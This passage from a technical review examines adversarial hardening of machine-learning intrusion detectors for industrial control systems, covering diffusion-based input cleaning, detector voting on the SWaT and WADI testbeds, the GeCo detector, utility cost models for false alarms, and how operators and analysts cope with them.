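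Suppose an attacker has shifted one feature from 0.50 to 0.53, and the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Anyone who saw only the noisy value could tell the altered feature from the original about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The network then rebuilds the record from what it has learned about unaltered ones, so the alteration mostly disappears. (An attacker who shifts many features at once leaves more of a trace.)

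But if a real attack differs from a routine connection by 0.03 in that feature, the noise hides that difference too. More noise removes larger alterations but also leaves the detector less information for telling attacks from routine connections.

### Six points of clean accuracy

Merzouk and colleagues used two public datasets of general computer-network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, so their results don't come from an industrial control system. In the main test, the attacker could change every feature by 0.03. The middle columns of the table follow from the paper's noise settings.

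| Noise steps | Share of original value left | Standard deviation of noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 86% | 2% |
| 44 | 99% | 0.15 | 80% | 78% |
| 90 | 96% | 0.29 | lower, no figure given | within about a point of clean accuracy |
| 600 | 16% | 0.99 | near guessing | near guessing |

With 44 steps, the cleaner restores much of the accuracy of a detector that was almost always wrong under attack, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered records by six points. Overall accuracy improves only if the attacker alters more than about 7% of all records. Attacks are usually much rarer, so an owner would have to justify cleaning by the harm a missed attack can do.

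Merzouk and colleagues also report only accuracy, so the six-point loss could come from false alarms, missed attacks or both. If accuracy fell equally on harmless and malicious records, the false positive rate would rise by six points. On the electric utility's traffic from Morin and Moore, that would add about 21,900 false alarms among 364,611 harmless packets.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker. The table gives the best result for each case.

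| Case | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations of 0.01 | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Alterations of 0.03 | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Alterations of 0.05 | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| Easiest of five attack methods to clean | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Hardest of five attack methods to clean | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| Noise added in smaller, equal steps | 81% | 78.5% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the number of steps that worked best on the altered test records, whereas an owner has to choose one number before knowing which attack method will be used. On UNSW-NB15, the best number was 17 for the hardest attack method and 46 for the main one.

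Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the best amount of noise is close to the size of the alteration. In their comparison, the variance of the best noise was around 0.03, about the same as the alteration. But variance is a squared quantity, so the alteration should be compared with the standard deviation, which was 0.17, almost six times as large. With the smaller, equal steps, the best result on UNSW-NB15 came after 43 steps, when the variance was only about 0.004. The rule therefore doesn't hold even across their own settings, and an owner would have to find the right amount by testing.

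### What cleaning takes to run

The paper gives no running times, but the sizes of the networks allow a rough estimate of the computation involved. One pass through the diffusion network takes about 8.3 million multiplications, and one through the detector takes about 1.3 million. Cleaning a record in 44 steps therefore takes roughly 280 times as much computation as classifying it.

That is no obstacle in a plant like SWaT, which produces one record per second, as long as the cleaner runs on an ordinary computer and not on the controller. It is harder on busy networks. The campus in Erbacher's staffing estimate handles 120 million packets per hour, and cleaning every packet would take about 12 trillion multiplications per second. The steps also have to run one after another, which adds delay. Merzouk and colleagues call computing the main challenge, especially for a detector that sits in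 the path of the traffic.

Larger noise steps would save time. A model that divided the process into 100 steps instead of 1,000 reached its best result after 19 steps on UNSW-NB15 and 11 on NSL-KDD, with similar accuracy at the standard noise settings. But at the gentler settings that gave the best results, the 1,000-step model did far better on UNSW-NB15.

The researchers tested every noise setting only on altered records aimed at the detector, not at the cleaner. They cite work by Kang, Song and Li on evading diffusion-based cleaning but leave such attackers to future research. The 78% is therefore the accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaner or doesn't respond to it. Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), presents the method as independent of the type of attack. That is true in the sense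 that the cleaner trains on no particular attack, but the spread in accuracy from 73.9% to 81.3% shows that the type still matters.

Cleaning may also suit classifiers better than anomaly detectors. The detector here was a classifier, and the diffusion model learned from both attack and harmless records, so it could rebuild an attack as an attack. A cleaner for an anomaly detector would learn only from normal operation, so it might rebuild an attack as normal operation and hide it from the detector. Merzouk and colleagues mention other researchers who use this effect for detection, much as an autoencoder does.

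Input cleaning has not progressed far beyond such tests. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still calls it "a potential direction" for intrusion detection.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an owner runs three detectors with independent errors, each with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows each voting rule applied to the utility's traffic.

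| Alarm if | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one detector, running alone, flags | 80% | 1% | 3,646 | 4.3% |
| any of the three flags | 99.2% | 2.97% | 10,829 | 1.9% |
| at least two flag | 89.6% | 0.03% | 109 | 63% |
| all three flag | 51.2% | 0.0001% | fewer than 1 | nearly 100% |

Accepting an alarm from any one detector raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and requiring all three to agree lowers both. The two-of-three rule seems to avoid this trade-off, since it catches more attacks than a single detector and raises 97% fewer false alarms.

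The gain depends on the detectors making their errors independently. In a plant, one odd but harmless event, such as a flushed bypass line, can set off every detector at once. If such events make up just 0.1% of harmless traffic, with each detector's overall false positive rate still at 1%, the two-of-three rule raises about 450 false alarms instead of 109, and precision falls to 29%. Under the all-three rule, false alarms rise from fewer than one to about 365. Detectors can also miss the same attacks, because some attacks barely disturb the readings and some alterations that fool one detector also fool others.

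The voting rule also affects how many detectors an attacker must fool. Under the any-alarm rule, an attacker must evade every detector to hide, but needs to set off only one to flood the staff with false alarms. The all-three rule reverses this, so evading one detector is enough to hide, but causing a false alarm requires setting off all three.

### Eight detectors on two water testbeds

In *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection*, Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023) combined eight published anomaly detectors on SWaT and WADI. The detectors ranged from one that caught 13 of the 36 SWaT attacks with no false alarms to Invariant, which caught 30 with 217 false alarms. Between them, the eight detectors caught 33.

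The researchers then tried voting, first on the raw alerts and then on cleaned ones. To clean them, they dropped Invariant's alerts that lasted ten seconds or less and another detector's alerts that lasted a single record, and they extended the alerts of two more detectors by a minute. Each cell gives attacks detected and false alarms.

| Detectors that must agree | SWaT, raw | SWaT, tidied | WADI, tidied |
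|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 and 160 | 32 and 40 | 13 and 8 |
| 2 | 30 and 68 | 29 and 15 | 13 and 2 |
| 3 | 26 and 60 | 25 and 7 | 8 and 8 |
| 4 | 17 and 34 | 16 and 6 | 7 and 2 |
| 5 | 14 and 16 | 13 and 5 | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The detectors' false alarms are far from independent. Independent false alarms would seldom coincide, but requiring three detectors to agree still left 60 in the raw alerts. Many came just after an attack, while the plant was still recovering and its readings were unusual.

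A false alarm here is one unbroken alert that overlaps no attack, however long it lasts. Counting this way is closer to what staff deal with than counting records, but the total can fall when more records are flagged and rise when fewer are. Accepting an alarm from any detector produced 160 false alarms, fewer than the 217 from Invariant alone, because neighbouring alerts merged into one or touched an attack and so counted as detections. On WADI, requiring three detectors instead of two raised the count from 2 to 8, perhaps because the stricter rule broke long alerts into pieces.

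The benefit of voting depended on the plant. On WADI, the two-detector rule caught 13 of 14 attacks with two false alarms, while no single detector caught more than nine. On SWaT, one of the simplest detectors, which looks for abrupt rises and falls, caught 26 attacks with two false alarms after its alerts were tidied. The three-detector rule caught fewer attacks than this detector and raised more false alarms. The two-detector rule caught 29 attacks but raised 15 false alarms over the recording of about 125 hours, or roughly three per day instead of the simple detector's one every two or three days.

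Tidying accounted for much of the improvement, but Wolsing and colleagues devised it after looking at the SWaT alerts and attacks. It also reduced false alarms on WADI, which makes it more credible. However, Invariant detected only 13 SWaT attacks, down from 30, though they suspect that many of the lost detections were random alerts that happened to overlap an attack.

They also gave each detector a weight and had software search for the best combination. With the weights it found, the detectors caught 28 SWaT attacks with six false alarms on tidied alerts. Weights that the researchers picked by hand did better, with 29 attacks caught and three false alarms. They found both sets of weights while working with the same attacks they tested on, so an owner without recorded attacks would be unlikely to match either result. In the weights found for the raw alerts, one detector, PASAD, received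 −0.91, so its alerts count against an alarm. With these weights, an alert from PASAD would cancel one from the strongest detector, and an attacker able to trigger PASAD could use it to hide.

An owner without attack data could use another plant's data to train the model that combines the detectors. A small neural network trained on WADI caught 27 SWaT attacks with 18 false alarms, and one trained on SWaT caught 11 WADI attacks with three false alarms. On WADI, the plain two-detector vote caught more attacks with fewer false alarms.

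Voting can also delay alarms. If three detectors respond to an attack after 5, 40 and 200 seconds, the any-alarm rule responds after 5 seconds and the two-of-three rule after 40. If the first alert has ended by then, the vote may miss the attack. An owner who ignores alerts of up to ten seconds also has to wait at least that long before trusting one. The owner has to train and run eight detectors instead of one, and Wolsing and colleagues warn that combining detectors makes it harder to work out why an alarm went off.

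The study used only recorded attacks, so it did not test an attacker who adapts to the combined detectors. Of the 26 SWaT attacks that the three-detector rule caught on raw alerts, nine never set off more than three detectors at once. In those nine, an attacker might have evaded the rule by silencing one detector.

### GeCo, a detector built from plant equations

In 2025, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, presented GeCo, a single detector that learns an equation for each sensor and actuator from records of normal operation. It tries every combination of up to three other readings and keeps the equation that predicts the next value best. For the SWaT tank it found

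next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is the physical relation between level and flow, with the two factors accounting for the tank's area and the units. Staff can check it against what they know of the plant, and each alarm shows which reading did not fit its equation.

Like the detector of Jia and colleagues, GeCo keeps a running total of prediction errors for each reading:

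new total = max(0, old total + prediction error − allowance)

The allowance is the average error in training plus one standard deviation, and the alarm sounds when the running total of error above the allowance reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 10 and an allowance of 0.5, an error of 1.0 per second triggers an alarm after 20 seconds, and an error of 0.6 triggers one after 100 seconds. An error that stays at 0.5 never triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore delays detection.

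| Dataset | Attacks detected | False alarms | Training time | Time per live record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 31 of 36 | 4 | 15.1 hours | 0.2 ms |
| WADI | 11 of 14 | 0 | 46.9 days | 0.1 ms |
| HAI (electrical testbed) | 45 of 50 | 8 | 1.3 days | 0.9 ms |
| BATADAL | 14 of 14 | 0 | 3.6 minutes | 1.7 ms |

The paper's text mentions six missed SWaT attacks, but its detection rate of 86.1% implies five. By comparison, 33 expert-written rules for SWaT caught 19 attacks with three false alarms.

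On SWaT, GeCo outperforms every unweighted vote in the earlier study that caught a similar number of attacks, though the two papers count false alarms differently. The GeCo paper ignores those within a minute of an attack, which lowers Invariant's count from 217 to 182. GeCo's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 0.6% of the harmless SWaT records, or roughly 40 minutes in total, much of it probably just after attacks. On WADI, the two-detector vote caught two more attacks than GeCo but raised two false alarms, while GeCo raised none.

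The researchers set the alarm threshold separately for each dataset, and the factor that scales it ranges from 1.3 to 8.0. An owner without recorded attacks would have less data for choosing the threshold. In a test with default settings on a simulated chemical process, GeCo caught all five attacks without a false alarm, but the test lasted only 6.7 hours.

GeCo runs quickly but trains slowly. The number of equations to try grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of readings, from 1.8 million for SWaT's 48 to 74 million for WADI's 122. The times in the table are for a server running 128 threads. Waiting 47 days for each new model would be impractical for a plant that replaces devices or changes settings every few months. Less training data would help, since using a tenth of the BATADAL data cut training time by 84% and hardly changed F1. The researchers didn't try this on WADI because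 training took so long.

GeCo's mistakes overlap with those of other detectors, which limits what an owner could gain by adding it to a vote. A combination of four simple checks missed every SWaT attack that GeCo missed, and three more complex detectors missed all but one of them.

No one tested GeCo against an attacker who adapts to it, though Wolsing and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method could help attackers stay hidden. They argue that such an attacker would have to falsify nearly all readings consistently, because most of the equations are linked through shared readings. This argument is plausible for large, sudden changes but weaker for an attacker who keeps every prediction error below the allowance, because the running total then never grows. The allowance limits how quickly such an attacker can push a reading away from its true value, but Wolsing and colleagues don't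 measure how much damage the attacker could still do within that limit.

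## What a false alarm costs an electric utility

On the SWaT water plant, Wolsing and colleagues' two-detector vote caught three more attacks than one of the simplest detectors but raised 13 more false alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the costs of missed attacks and false alarms. Morin and Moore estimated both in dollars for an electric utility and looked for the alarm threshold with the lowest total cost. They didn't apply their model to hardening, but a small extension would show how many outages a hardened detector must prevent to pay for its extra false alarms. That number depends heavily on the kind of outage assumed.

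### The cheapest threshold

At a given alarm threshold, the expected cost per packet is

p × β(α) × b + (1 − p) × α × a

The symbols mean:

- α: the false positive rate
- β(α): the share of attacks that the detector misses at that false positive rate, or one minus the detection rate
- p: the probability that a packet is malicious
- a: the cost of one false alarm
- b: the cost of one missed attack

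Lowering the threshold slightly raises α. The second term grows because staff review more false alarms, and the first term shrinks because the detector misses fewer attacks. The change pays as long as the saving exceeds the extra cost. At the cheapest point the two are equal, so the derivative of the expected cost with respect to α is zero:

p × β′(α) × b + (1 − p) × a = 0

which gives

β′(α) = −((1 − p) / p) × (a / b)

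Here β′(α) is the change in the miss rate per unit of false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate, so its slope is −β′(α). The curve is steep at its left end, where allowing a few more false alarms catches many more attacks, and flattens towards the right. If attacks are rare or outages cost little, the lowest-cost point lies far to the left, with few alarms and many missed attacks. More frequent attacks or costlier outages move it to the right.

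### Pricing the two mistakes

In the model, a false alarm costs only the time of the analyst who reviews it. Morin and Moore took a figure of 1,700 reviewed alerts a day from an industry report and assumed a team of 25 analysts working eight hours each, which gives 8.5 alerts per analyst-hour. At that rate, one analyst reviews 16,320 alerts a year, so salary and benefits come to $9.89 per alert. The review rate is shaky because the alert and analyst counts come from different surveys. One of them found that large companies often employ 26 to 100 analysts. A team of 50 handling the same 1,700 alerts would double the cost per alert.

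A missed attack is priced as a momentary outage for every household in the area, at $3.90 per household. That figure comes from *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers* (Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell, 2015), which pooled surveys that ten utilities ran between 1989 and 2012. A missed attack therefore costs $30,194 in the Tulsa suburb of Claremore, $990,245 in Tulsa, $1.37 million in Oklahoma County and $2.23 million in Dallas.

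### Three analysts for Dallas, none for Claremore

Morin and Moore assumed 2,000 packets a day and tried six values for the annual probability of an attack that would cause an outage. Their published costs match a conversion of 99% to an average of 4.6 such attacks a year, 50% to 0.69 and 10% to 0.11. The operating points can also be worked out from those costs, and there are only five apart from raising no alarms.

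| Attacks detected | False positive rate | False alarms a year | Annual cost of reviewing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 178 | $1,762 |
| 49% | 0.07% | 527 | $5,216 |
| 56% | 0.44% | 3,192 | $31,566 |
| 88% | 2.7% | 19,590 | $193,741 |
| 100% | 5.6% | 41,124 | $406,711 |

The next table shows the cheapest choice for each place, as the share of attacks detected and the number of analysts.

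| Annual attack probability | Dallas | Oklahoma County | Tulsa | Claremore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 49%, 1 |
| 75% | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 88%, 2 | 40%, 1 |
| 50% | 88%, 2 | 88%, 2 | 88%, 2 | 40%, 1 |
| 25% | 88%, 2 | 56%, 1 | 49%, 1 | 40%, 1 |
| 10% | 49%, 1 | 49%, 1 | 49%, 1 | 0%, 0 |
| 1% | 40%, 1 | 40%, 1 | 40%, 1 | 0%, 0 |

At 99%, Dallas needs three analysts to review about 113 false alarms a day. Only about one packet in 159,000 is malicious in that scenario, so the base-rate problem is severe. But a missed attack costs about 226,000 times as much as a false alarm.

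Catching the last 12% of attacks costs an extra $213,000 a year, more than half of the $406,711. At a probability of 75%, missing those attacks would cost Dallas about $360,000 a year, so the extra reviews are worth the money. At 50%, missing them would cost $180,000, which is less than the reviews cost, so two analysts are enough. In Claremore at 10%, the cheapest policy is to review nothing and accept an average loss of $3,181 a year.

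The costs cover only the minutes that analysts spend on false alarms, not their full salaries. Claremore's one analyst at 25% has 178 false alarms a year to review, or about 21 hours of work. A full-time analyst costs about $161,000 on the same assumptions, more than the $139,000 that Claremore would lose in the worst scenario if it missed every attack. The town would have to share an analyst with other utilities or give the job to someone already on staff. In Dallas, attacks may come at night, and keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes four or five full-time analysts, more than the model assigns to the city.

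The assumption of 2,000 packets a day matters just as much. At that rate, the 364,817 packets in the dataset would take half a year to arrive, which seems slow for several control stations that poll remote units at regular intervals. A utility whose network carried 200,000 packets a day would pay a hundred times as much for the same false positive rate, unless software grouped the alarms. Morin and Moore also modelled a metal 3D-printing workshop with only ten packets a day. For the fastest printer, a false positive rate of over 20% was cheapest when attacks were likely.

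### How many outages hardening must prevent

Suppose hardening raises the utility's false positive rate by one percentage point. The figures that follow are not in Morin and Moore's paper, but they use its inputs. One percentage point means 20 more false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year, and reviewing them costs about $72,000. To break even, hardening must prevent this many missed outages a year:

extra false alarms per year × a / b

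The result is 0.03 for Dallas, 0.07 for Tulsa and 2.4 for Claremore. When the expected number of outages is well below one, it almost equals the probability of an outage, so hardening pays if it cuts the yearly probability of a missed outage by about 3 percentage points in Dallas or 7 in Tulsa. In Claremore, hardening would have to prevent more than two outages a year. Even in the worst scenario, all the attacks that Claremore's detector misses cost $71,548 a year, slightly less than the extra reviews, so hardening at this price doesn't pay there in any scenario.

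The less often attackers strike, the more the detection rate must rise to break even. Dallas needs a rise of 0.7 percentage points with 4.6 attacks a year, 4.7 points with 0.69 attacks, and 31 points with 0.11. Tulsa needs 1.6, 10.5 and 69 points at the same three rates.

These gains are averages over all attacks, including undisguised ones. Venturi and colleagues' hardened classifiers detected 17 percentage points more of the altered attacks. If attackers disguise one attack in ten, and hardening changes nothing for the rest, the average gain is 1.7 points. That would be enough for Dallas if it faced 4.6 attacks a year, but not if it faced 0.69.

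The same calculation gives a rough cost for the added false alarms in other hardening studies. On one reading of the tables by Gurung and colleagues, retraining added about two points to the false positive rate, which would cost this utility $144,000 a year. If the input cleaner of Merzouk and colleagues added six points, it would cost $433,000 a year, and Dallas would have to avoid one missed outage about every five years to justify the expense. Neither study used traffic from a utility, so these figures indicate only the scale of the cost.

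This assumes that the operator does not change the threshold. An operator who can change it should compare the lowest expected cost on the original ROC curve with the lowest on the hardened one. The penalty for extra false alarms may then be much smaller. At a probability of 25%, for example, running the detector saves Claremore only about $1,700 a year compared with switching it off. A hardened version that raised too many false alarms could cost the town at most that much, because the town could stop using it.

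### Newer prices, longer outages and businesses

*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) replaced the old outage surveys with more than 9,000 new responses from customers of US utilities. It estimates that a momentary outage costs $1.83 per household, less than half of what Morin and Moore assumed, but $548 per non-residential customer. Morin and Moore left businesses out because they couldn't find local counts of commercial and industrial buildings, and they called their outage costs conservative for that reason.

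The utilities in the new survey serve about one non-residential customer for every 11 households. If Dallas has the same mix, a momentary outage there costs about $29.5 million, of which households bear only about $1 million. Analysts' median pay has also risen, to $129,180 in May 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This raises the cost of reviewing an alert to about $12 and the cost of an extra percentage point of false positives to $87,000 a year.

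The table gives the number of missed outages that hardening must prevent each year to pay for one extra percentage point.

| Assumed outage | Dallas | Tulsa | Claremore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary, households only, original prices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| Momentary, households only, newer prices | 0.08 | 0.19 | 6.1 |
| Momentary, businesses included, newer prices | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.22 |
| Eight hours, businesses included, newer prices | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |

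Including businesses reverses the result for Claremore. Hardening would now pay for itself if it prevented one momentary outage every four or five years, or one eight-hour outage about every 65 years.

It is hard to say which row fits a real attack. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*, the average major outage in 2024 lasted 11.8 hours, and outages cost business customers an average of $6,031. But high costs often coincided with extreme weather, so the averages don't show how long an attack would keep the power off. Berkeley Lab says its calculator covers localised outages of up to 24 hours, and it uses a separate tool for widespread outages lasting from a day to two weeks. The last row, a citywide blackout, therefore applies the survey prices beyond the calculator's intended range. None of the rows includes injuries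 or damage to the utility's own equipment, either of which would make a missed attack more expensive.

Customers bear the outage costs in the table, while the utility pays the analysts, so a utility that counted only its own losses would accept fewer false alarms than the model recommends. Many operators of industrial control systems are already reluctant to spend because the threats have rarely turned into actual attacks, according to *Securing Wastewater Collection Systems from Accidental and Intentional Harm* by Papa, Casper and Moore.

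A follow-up by some of the same researchers puts a much lower price on a missed attack. Howe, Morin and colleagues, in *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*, assume that only 1% of missed malicious packets lead to a loss. With an outage costing about $1 million, each miss costs $10,000, and an extra percentage point of false positives pays only if the detector catches about seven more malicious packets a year. (The earlier model doesn't need this discount, because its attack probability counts only attacks that would cause an outage.)

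Howe and colleagues then divide the $10,000 by four because their data contain four types of attack. This is hard to justify, since the existence of other attack types doesn't make a missed packet less harmful. In another scenario they scale the price by how common each type is, so missing a packet of the cheapest type costs only $110. But a detector already misses fewer packets of a rare type because there are fewer of them, so this counts rarity twice. With prices like these, a hardened detector could stop detecting a rare attack type altogether, as Ahsan and Liu's did with port scans, and the total cost would hardly change.

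Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to weigh each error by its cost, and their experiments show that accuracy is a poor guide to the cost of errors. In a scenario with very expensive attacks, the electric utility's cost-weighted classifier raised about ten times as many false alarms as an ordinary one and its accuracy was about 10% lower, but its errors cost almost 90% less. These attacks are ten times as expensive as in the baseline according to the paper's text, but a hundred times as expensive according to its table of inputs.

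### When a false alarm cuts off the power

Staff who believe a false alarm may disconnect part of the grid. Suppose they cut off 1,000 households and 91 businesses for two hours. At the prices of Larsen and colleagues, $10.91 per household and $3,571 per business, that costs about $336,000, as much as reviewing 28,000 alerts. If a false alarm has a probability q of causing a disconnection that costs s, then

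a = cost of review + q × s

One needless disconnection every four years would therefore double the cost of an extra percentage point of false positives. Morin and Moore acknowledge that many false positives have large opportunity costs, but in their model the only cost of a false positive is analyst time.

*Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (2026) accounts for a detector's errors when planning grid operations, with one penalty for a false alarm and another, often larger, for a missed attack. The method can therefore reflect costly false alarms, but someone still has to choose the penalties.

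Morin and Moore also assume that an analyst who reviews a real alarm always recognises the attack and stops it in time. If reviews stop only half of the attacks, a hardened detector has to catch twice as many additional attacks to break even. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) handles this uncertainty better. It simulates 144 combinations of assumptions to compare rules for deciding whether to escalate an alarm. The share of attacks that a review resolves ranges from 50% to 100%, and the cost of a missed attack ranges from one to 300 times that of a needless escalation.

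One of the study's own three rules was cheapest in every combination, but which one varied. The rule that delays the decision by six hours was cheapest in 113 combinations, partly because the cost model assigns no cost to waiting. The study calculates that deciding at once would be better if an attack in progress did more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of its total damage per hour. An attack on a power grid could easily do damage that quickly, which limits how far a utility can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence.

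### Attackers who respond to the detector

The model treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. *Optimal classification with outcome performativity* (2025) analyses classification rules that change how often people engage in the behaviour being judged. In the utility's case, p would depend on how sensitive the detector is, and the condition for the cheapest point would gain a third term:

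p × β′(α) × b + (1 − p) × a + p′(α) × (β(α) × b − α × a) = 0

Here p′(α) is the change in the probability of an attack as the false positive rate rises. If a more sensitive detector deters attackers, p′(α) is negative. The bracket is positive whenever the detector still misses a fair share of attacks, because an outage costs much more than a review. The third term then favours a lower threshold than the original model recommends.

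Ignoring this effect could lead a utility like Claremore to hire too few analysts. With no analysts and an attack probability of 10%, its expected loss is $3,181 a year. If attackers learned that nobody was watching and began to strike 4.6 times a year, the loss would rise to $139,000, and hiring nobody would no longer be the cheapest option.

Deterrence isn't certain, though, since attackers may not know how sensitive the detector is. They may also respond to a better detector by disguising their attacks more carefully, which raises β at every threshold, or by raising α with deliberate false alarms, as in Ahsan and Liu's study. Hardening could therefore be worth more than the break-even figures suggest if it persuades attackers to go elsewhere, because it would prevent outages that never show up as detections. It could be worth less if they switch to an alteration that the detector wasn't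 trained on, because the utility would pay for the extra false alarms and prevent few outages.

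## How many false alarms operators and analysts accept

Morin and Moore assume in their model that analysts look at the last false alarm of the day as carefully as the first. Interviews and experiments give some idea of how people cope with false alarms in practice, but few come from plants. No one seems to have established how many false alarms plant staff will accept, and security staff disagree about whether false alarms are a serious problem.

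### Operators and analysts

A control-room operator runs the process and gets an alarm when, for example, a tank is too full or a pump has stopped. There is usually a known response. A security analyst investigates possible intrusions, typically in a security operations centre that monitors a whole organisation or several clients. In many centres, junior analysts check each alert first and pass on those they can't resolve.

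A detector that reads plant data could send its alarms to operators or to analysts. If it flags the twice-yearly flush of a bypass line, the operator who ordered the flush can dismiss the alarm in seconds, but an analyst in another city may have to phone the plant to learn the cause. If it flags an unknown laptop on the network, the analyst is better placed to handle it, and the operator can do little.

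False alarms also harm analysts and operators differently. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while it distracts an operator from the process and may lead the operator to shut down equipment that was working properly.

### The limits in alarm standards

In the process industries, ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, both list about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or about 144 a day, as an acceptable average in normal operation. Both list about twice that rate as the most an operator can manage.

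The table compares that allowance with false-alarm figures for the SWaT water plant, which produces one record per second. It assumes one operator position receives all the alarms.

| Detector | What counts as one alarm | False alarms per day | Compared with 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | an unbroken alert | fewer than 1 | under 1% |
| Vote of two detectors out of eight | an unbroken alert | about 3 | 2% |
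| Any detector held to Blakely's false positive rate of 0.1% | a flagged record | 86 | 60% |
| Ghosh and colleagues' network with a smoothing filter | a flagged record | about 460 | three times as many |
| Jia and colleagues' anomaly detector | a flagged record | about 4,300 | 30 times as many |

If every flagged record counted as an alarm, a false positive rate of 0.17% would use up the operator's whole alarm allowance. Grouping consecutive records into one alert can produce far fewer alarms, so the standards can't be applied to a detector until someone decides what the operator will see as one alarm.

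Even then, the limits are only an indirect guide. They cover all the alarms an operator receives, most of which should be real alarms about the process. A detector that used 60% of the allowance on false alarms would leave little room for those. The limits also depend on the operator knowing how to respond to each alarm. Ten minutes may be plenty of time to deal with a high tank level but far too little to work out whether someone has tampered with a sensor.

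The standards limit the operator's workload but have little bearing on whether the operator believes an alarm. One intrusion alarm a day is well within the limit, but if every one has been false for three years, the operator has good reason to stop taking them seriously.

### Why plants seldom use these detectors

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems. They wanted to know why plants rarely use AI-based detectors, even though these can detect attacks. The barriers they identified included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Practitioners also often struggled with work beyond detection, such as diagnosing what caused an alarm.

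If diagnosis is the hard part, the number of false alarms a plant can accept depends on how long each one takes to explain. Thirty false alarms that take two minutes each occupy an operator for an hour, while three that take two hours each occupy an operator for six. If a hardening study reports only the false positive rate, the second case will look better even though it takes more of the operator's time.

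Hardening may affect how long analysts spend on each alarm as well as how many alarms they get. For example, an alarm from several combined detectors is harder to explain than one from GeCo, which points to a single reading. University of Bristol researchers added explanations to a machine-learning detector for industrial plants to encourage operators to adopt it, according to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM.

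Explanations help only if staff can check them. SANS, a security training organisation, found in a 2025 survey that only about one in eight organisations could see all stages of an attack on their industrial systems. Monitoring was strongest at the enterprise level and dropped sharply at the controllers and field devices, where an operator would check whether a suspicious tank level was real.

Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model works. A pilot would also be a good opportunity to count false alarms on the plant's own data and time how long staff take to resolve them.

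### Do analysts mind false alarms?

Two interview studies of security operations centres seem to contradict each other. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) began with a survey of 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools often produce false positives, two disagreed and four were neutral. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not. One respondent said that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another put it at 50 in 200.

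The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives but that the team still had to look at them. So this centre kept operating with one real alarm in a hundred, but that doesn't mean its staff found the ratio acceptable.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers. Seven of the analysts and eight of the managers said that false positives were not a major issue, so the managers weren't playing down a problem that their staff complained about. (According to the paper's introduction, nobody considered false positives a major issue, but the results table shows one analyst and two managers who did.) Low visibility into the network bothered both groups far more.

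The findings conflict partly because Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues reported whether they were a major problem. An analyst can see false positives often without considering them a major problem. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants corrected false positives by hand as they came up, which they call tuning, and one manager was proud of how well his team did it. Another pointed out that he could eliminate every false positive if he was willing to miss some real attacks.

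The two groups may also have meant different things by "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the detector correctly found what it was designed to detect but there was a legitimate reason for it. One centre received a flood of alerts about outdated versions of Java because its clients had chosen to keep running them. According to the paper, the lead analyst's 99% were mostly benign triggers.

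Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are attacks, 940 are benign triggers and 50 are errors by the detector. The false-positive share is 99% if an analyst counts every alarm that isn't an attack, but 5% if the analyst counts only the detector's errors. An analyst who uses the narrower definition may well say that false positives aren't a big problem.

Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which would include most benign triggers. But their interviewees may have used a narrower meaning that excludes benign triggers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has asked the same people about both definitions.

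The samples also differ, since ten of Alahmadi and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked for centres that serve outside clients, compared with five of Kokulu and colleagues' 18. Analysts at these centres often know less about the network they watch, and some described pressure to report anything suspicious to avoid looking incompetent or risking a fine. Both studies are small, and neither lists a power or water company among its sectors.

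### Why the distinction matters for hardening

Benchmarks such as SWaT count benign triggers and narrow false alarms together. An anomaly detector that flags the bypass flush, a benign trigger, is working as designed because the flush deviates from normal operation. A narrow false alarm is a mistake, because the detector has flagged normal operation.

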